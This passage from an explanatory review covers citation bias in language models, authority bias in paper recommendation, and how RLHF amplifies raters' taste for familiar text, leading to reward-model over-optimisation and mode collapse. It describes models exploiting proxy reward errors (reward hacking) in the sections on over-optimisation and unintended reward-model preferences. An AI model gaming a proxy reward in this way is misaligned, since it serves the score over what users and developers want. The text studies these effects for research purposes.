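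*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined ten models, including GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, and found that their real references had median citation counts between 359 and 1,132, compared with medians of 50 to 100 for the fields as a whole. Some of this gap may not be specific to language models, because humans also cite well-known papers more often, for the same reason that a randomly chosen link tends to lead to a hub. If citation counts are log-normal with a standard deviation σ on the logarithmic scale, picking papers in proportion to their citations multiplies the median by e^(σ²). With σ = 1.5, that factor is about 9.5, which would raise medians of 50 to 100 to between about 470 and 950 even without a language model.

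Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the best comparison for newer models in *Citing Less Critically*. They took language-processing papers published in 2025, removed 63,944 sentences containing citations, and had six models write replacements with the same number of references. When citing work to support a claim, GPT-5.1 chose papers with about 3.6 times as many citations as those the human authors chose, and DeepSeek V3.2 about 4.5 times as many. The gap was much smaller for citations that disagreed with earlier work, and for these two older models chose less-cited papers than the human authors did.

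Some of this gap may reflect human habits. Between 7 and 10 per cent of the human citations that Liu and colleagues could trace were to work by the citing authors or their direct collaborators, compared with at most 1.6 per cent for any model. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) also finds that human reference lists contain many citations that have little to do with the topic. A model's suggestions can therefore differ from the human citations without being worse.

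It's uncertain whether language models with search also favor highly cited papers. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 live web search for about 600 of the sentences, but measured only the tone of its citations, which remained less critical than the originals. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence against such a bias: users of Bing, its example of AI-assisted search, found papers with fewer existing citations. Authors who began using language models also cited work with 2.3 per cent lower citation impact than expected from a comparison with non-users. But these authors chose which suggestions to keep, so the suggestions could still be biased toward highly cited papers.

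Ai2's research assistant Asta searches the literature and writes summaries with citations. Its developers have published counts of how often it cites each paper, but *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) notes that the data don't connect the cited papers to users' questions. From the counts alone, readers can't tell whether a paper with a high count answers many questions well or whether Asta cites it regardless of relevance.

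### Credentials against content

Researchers can test whether popularity displaces evidence by holding a paper's content fixed and changing only its credentials. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 250 computer science questions, each with ten candidate papers. The models saw every paper's title and abstract, along with its venue, citation count, and authors' affiliations and publication records. They had to pick the paper that best addressed the question.

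When the researchers swapped the credentials of high-prestige and low-prestige papers, 39.2 per cent of the picks changed. The rate ranged from 22.4 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 63.2 per cent for Llama 3.1, a much smaller model. These figures probably overstate the effect. The models ran on their providers' default settings, which usually involve some randomness, so some picks might have changed if the researchers had just repeated the question.

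The high-prestige papers made up 30 per cent of the candidates. They received 52.1 per cent of the picks with their own credentials but only 32.5 per cent after the swap, a drop that randomness can't easily explain. Most of their advantage therefore came from the credentials rather than the title or abstract. Citation counts seem to have been a minor part of this. In a pilot with three small models, venue had the largest influence, about two and a half times that of citations.

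The evidence is weaker for the most capable models. In another condition, Jinadu and colleagues gave mid-ranking papers inflated credentials. Qwen 2.5, a small model, picked these papers 1.43 times as often as expected by chance, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked them slightly less often than chance.

Venue and citations can be evidence of quality that an abstract doesn't show, so a model that changes its pick because of them isn't always making a mistake. A newcomer who wants the standard work on a topic, for example, may reasonably prefer a well-known paper. Credentials are a poorer guide when the user asks which paper addresses a narrow question and the abstracts contain the answer. Telling the models to judge only the content lowered the share of changed picks from 44.2 to 31.4 per cent. Mentions of prestige in their explanations fell much further, from 31.6 to 7.6 per cent, so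 a user can't rely on the explanation to tell whether credentials affected the choice.

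## Familiar wording in models trained on human ratings

A model that has only learned to continue text makes an awkward assistant, so developers train it further. They usually start with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model imitates example answers. They then use *preference training*, which is based on people's judgements of which answers are better. Raters are meant to reward quality, but they also tend to favour familiar text, and training can turn a slight preference for it into a strong one.

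### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. People see two answers to the same request and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score r, to predict these choices. It usually assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Answers with equal scores each win half the time, and a lead of 1 wins 73 per cent of the time.
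3. Developers train the language model to write answers with high scores, subject to a penalty for moving away from its starting point.

If p_ref is the starting model and p the trained one, the third step maximises

average of r − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β is the strength of the penalty. The target is the quality of the answers, the proxy is r, and a lower β means more selection pressure. A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but aims at the same optimum. Developers also use AI judges in place of people. The scores then inherit the judging model's blind spots, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out.

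### Raters and familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested whether raters favour familiar text even when it is no more correct. They used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness, and picked out 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings. To measure familiarity, they took the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) under a *base model*, one trained only to predict text. Then they fitted the formula

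r = quality + α · ln p_ref,

in which a positive α means that raters favour text the base model finds likely.

The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more familiar than its rival had 1.4 to 1.5 times the odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating. In four preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance, though the ratings in one dataset came from GPT-4 rather than people.

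However, equally correct answers can differ in quality. A clear, fluent answer is easier for a base model to predict than a clumsy one, and raters have good reason to call it more helpful. Some of α may therefore reflect real quality. The data show that raters favour predictable text for reasons other than correctness, but they don't measure how often this is a mistake.

### From a slight preference to a dominant one

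To find the best p for a given request, set the derivative of the training objective with respect to each answer's probability p(y) to zero:

r(y) − β · [ln(p(y)/p_ref(y)) + 1] − λ = 0,

where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for p(y) gives

p(y) ∝ p_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

If r is quality plus α · ln p_ref, the exponential contains a factor p_ref^(α/β), so

p(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(quality(y)/β).

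When several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the exponent affects their relative probabilities. If α is zero, the trained model keeps the starting model's proportions, while any positive α makes the most likely answer even more likely.

Suppose a user asks for a one-word name for a ship's cat, and the starting model gives three equally good names probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With an exponent of 4, these become proportional to 0.0625, 0.0081 and 0.0016, or about 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. Taking α as 0.6, between the two estimates, the shares depend on β as follows:

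| β | Exponent | First name | Second name | Third name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 86.6% | 11.2% | 2.2% |
| 0.06 | 11 | 99.6% | 0.4% | Under 0.1% |

The table applies only to very short answers, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, whereas the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, the average is a hundredth of the total, so with β at 0.1 the exponent would be 1.06 instead of 7.

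For longer answers, it is safer to start from the raters' choices. If they prefer A to B with odds of o to 1, the formula multiplies the ratio of A to B in the model's output by o^(1/β). Suppose raters choose the more familiar of two equally good answers 54 per cent of the time, which is odds of 1.17 to 1. The ratio of the familiar answer to the other then rises by a factor of about 5 if β is 0.1, 25 if β is 0.05 and 9 million if β is 0.01. A bias that would be hard to notice in the ratings can therefore lead the model to give the familiar answer nearly every time.

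These results describe the optimum, which training may not reach. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, varied β and found that the model's behaviour at first changed at the same speed whatever β was, then levelled off at about half the change the formula implies. Their standard runs used a β of 0.005, and in one experiment the model behaved as if β were between 0.003 and 0.007 higher than its set value. The formula therefore exaggerates the effect of a very low β. Values of β from different projects are also hard to compare, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

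The same mathematics applies to any error in the scores. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) shows that RLHF improves outcomes when the reward matches what users want, but can amplify the error when it does not.

### A true score that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Checking a model against human ratings throughout training would have cost too much, so they replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these choices. They then optimised language models against each proxy and tracked the scores the gold model gave their answers.

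As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. With a and b fitted to the data, the gold score followed

- d · (a − b·d) for best-of-n selection,
- d · (a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, then confirmed it for n up to 60,000.

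Larger proxies and more comparisons led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly did better than chance. Penalising divergence, much like stopping early, limited how far the language model moved but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They interpret a as partly a measure of regressional Goodhart and attribute b mostly to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Independent, normally distributed errors alone could not have made the gold score fall, but heavy-tailed errors could have.

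Using one reward model as the truth is a serious limitation here because this gold model had itself learned from human ratings. If raters favour familiar text, the gold model probably gives it higher scores too, and a drift towards familiar wording would count as an improvement in the experiment. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between ratings and what people want. The gold and proxy models also had the same basic design, so they may have shared errors that human judges would have caught.

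### Over-optimisation in current training

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how far optimisation can usefully go with a given amount of data. In their theoretical model, the gain in true quality is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of quality among possible answers, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given request. Once K passes the logarithm, the bound stops rising, and further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, fitted this pattern closely.

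Adding data therefore improves results slowly. If the gain from M comparisons grows with √(ln M), going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 25 per cent. More comparisons also do not remove a bias that the raters share. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve the preference for typical answers, because the reward model correctly predicts what raters choose.

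Reward models also learn preferences that nobody intended. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the main problem was formatting. A typical answer from their trained models had about 16 headings or bold phrases and 15 list markers. Removing them all without changing anything else lowered the answer's score by about half a standard deviation.

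Wang and colleagues then changed how the reward model scored headings, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources, in eight combinations. Two of the resulting models, which scored summaries higher and headings lower, made answers much longer. In the worse case, 48 per cent of answers hit the length limit. A developer who corrects one unwanted preference can therefore make another problem worse.

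Developers can predict some of these side effects by sampling answers from the current model, scoring them with the old and new reward models, and seeing which features go with a rise in score. The expected change in a feature, such as the number of headings, is proportional to its covariance with the change in score among answers to the same request. This forecast explained 82 per cent of the change in formatting and length after 200 training steps, excluding the two reward models that led to very long answers.

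Quality was harder to forecast. Wang and colleagues used the same method to predict the gap between the proxy score and the scores of two stronger reward models. Over the first 30 steps, the predicted and actual rankings of the altered reward models had a correlation of 0.94, but by step 200 the ranking had reversed. For three real upgrades of the reward model, the ranking stayed the same.

A reward model or a DPO-trained model is usually tested on how often it ranks the preferred answer first in pairs it has not seen. It can also do well on this test while the text it is meant to improve gets worse. *ECHO* (2026) found that preference training can drastically reduce a model's vocabulary while this ranking accuracy stays high. Across training runs, accuracy correlated at −0.78 with an outside judge's verdict, so choosing the run with the best accuracy would tend to select worse text. The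 paper traces the failure to a shift in the model's internal activity that affects preferred and rejected answers alike. The training objective barely penalises this shift.

### Explaining the loss of variety

Models often lose variety after training on human ratings, an effect called *mode collapse*. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model for stories beginning "Without a goodbye", it wrote three in which a woman called Elara vanishes, leaving her side of the bed cold. Raters' preference for familiar text is one of several possible explanations.

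Much of the loss of variety can occur before preference training begins. Zhang and colleagues followed a model with 70 billion parameters through training and measured how much its poems differed in meaning. This variety fell from 45.4 per cent in the base model to 20.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 per cent after DPO. About 70 per cent of the drop therefore came before preference training, although each stage roughly halved the variety that was left.

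Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared three versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published its training data and intermediate stages. They measured how much 16 answers to the same request differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. The table gives the changes as percentages of the base model's variety:

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
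|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think version learned from long worked solutions written by just two other models, while Instruct learned from a broader mix. Instruct started its fine-tuning from the Think model and regained some of the variety that Think had lost. This suggests the examples matter at least as much as the training method. Human taste could still have had an indirect effect, because the models that wrote the examples had themselves been through further training.

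Other research disagrees about which training stage reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After DPO, all the sampled answers to a question had the same meaning for 40 to 79 per cent of the questions in one test. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that fine-tuned models can also be more varied than the data they should match, depending on the model and the dataset. A single cause that always acts at the same stage therefore seems unlikely.

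Another possible cause is the training objective. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same formula for the optimum, but their argument doesn't require raters to be biased. With β at 0.001, a difference of 0.01 in score multiplies the ratio of two answers by e^10, or about 22,000. Even a meaningless difference can therefore eliminate all but one answer. If two answers have the same score, training leaves their ratio unchanged, so a good answer that started out rare stays rare. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise argues that the collapse follows from maximising average reward, so tuning the penalty carefully can't fully prevent it.

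Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect in practice. RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning and kept 93 per cent of its variety. However, its training may have ended long before the optimum, and its stories were no better than the base model's.

These theories differ in which answer should survive. It should be the base model's favourite if the cause is raters' taste for familiar text, but it could be any good answer if the cause is arbitrary differences in score. *The One-Word Census* (2026) offers a rough test. It asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, and in the median category the most common answer made up 58 per cent of answers. When the models could give any English word, 46 per cent of the answers were "serendipity", one of the rarest of the 122 words they chose. Across categories, an answer's share was unrelated to how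 common the word is, with a correlation of 0.08.

This is good evidence against the idea that models settle on the most frequent word. It is weaker evidence against Zhang and colleagues, who measure how likely an answer is *given the request*, because people asked to name a word may well choose "serendipity" much more often than they use it. A better test would compare each model's most common answer with the probabilities its own base model gives to the same answers.

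Some loss of variety is also desirable, because a model that stops making mistakes gives fewer different answers. Karouzos and colleagues separated out this effect by looking only at correct answers. In a test of following instructions, 83 per cent of the loss of variety remained among correct answers, compared with 38 per cent in a programming test. In story writing, the trained models' stories beat the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time, but the effective number of different stories among 16 attempts fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. The trained models' stories were more similar to one another even though they used a wider range of words and phrases, so counting distinct phrases would not have revealed the loss.

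AI judges could make the problem worse if training also made them favour predictable writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of small models through training, both as writers and as judges of each other's stories. Supervised fine-tuning made the stories 9 and 25 per cent more predictable to a base model from the other family, and DPO did not increase this further. As judges, the trained models were hardly more likely to pick the more predictable story than their base models were. Because the study used only ten prompts, it could have missed an increase of up to about 5 percentage points. Training did make the judges more sensitive to story length and to the order of the two stories.

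### Restoring variety

The easiest remedy is to change the request. Zhang and colleagues propose *verbalized sampling*, in which the user asks for several answers, with a probability for each, instead of one. They reason that a model that favours typical replies will answer a request for one joke with the most typical joke, but will include some variety when asked for a range of jokes. In creative writing, the method increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. In the model they followed through training, verbalized sampling kept about 67 per cent of the base model's variety after DPO, compared with 24 per cent for ordinary requests.

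Asking a model for a plain list of responses can make them more varied, but asking for probabilities as well increases variety further. On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. For stories, a plain list made almost no difference (2.74 and 2.76), but adding probabilities raised the rating to 3.06.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling, which asks a model for answers along with their probabilities, did about as well as asking for all the answers, or slightly worse. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o covered 93 per cent of the answers within 100 attempts when asked for all of them, and 87 per cent when also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities, covering 94 per cent rather than 92. *Generative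 Monoculture in Large Language Models*, an earlier study of book reviews and code, concluded that changing prompts and sampling was not enough to fix the lack of variety.

Verbalized sampling restores the base model's preferences along with its variety. When Zhang and colleagues asked one model for US states, the probabilities it gave closely matched how often each state's name appears in a large collection of web text. Sampling from these probabilities gives more variety than always naming California or Texas, but it still favours the states that people write about most.

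Other remedies change how the model is trained. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists methods that select good but rare answers as training examples or reward novelty directly. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the scores of good answers that the starting model finds unlikely. In the example of the ship's cat, bonuses of β · ln(0.5/0.3) for the second name and β · ln(0.5/0.2) for the third would give all three names a probability of one third. In their experiments with language models and a model that designs molecules, this method increased variety without lowering quality.

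This method gives bonuses only to answers already rated as good, so it depends on accurate quality scores. If the reward model underrates an answer because its wording is unfamiliar, the answer may not qualify for a bonus.

Collecting new ratings as the model changes would help because they would cover the kinds of answers the model now writes. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, would raise the final gold score by b · d · ln k, assuming that a and b stay the same in every round and that distances add across rounds. New ratings would not correct for familiarity, however, if the new raters had the same taste as the old ones.
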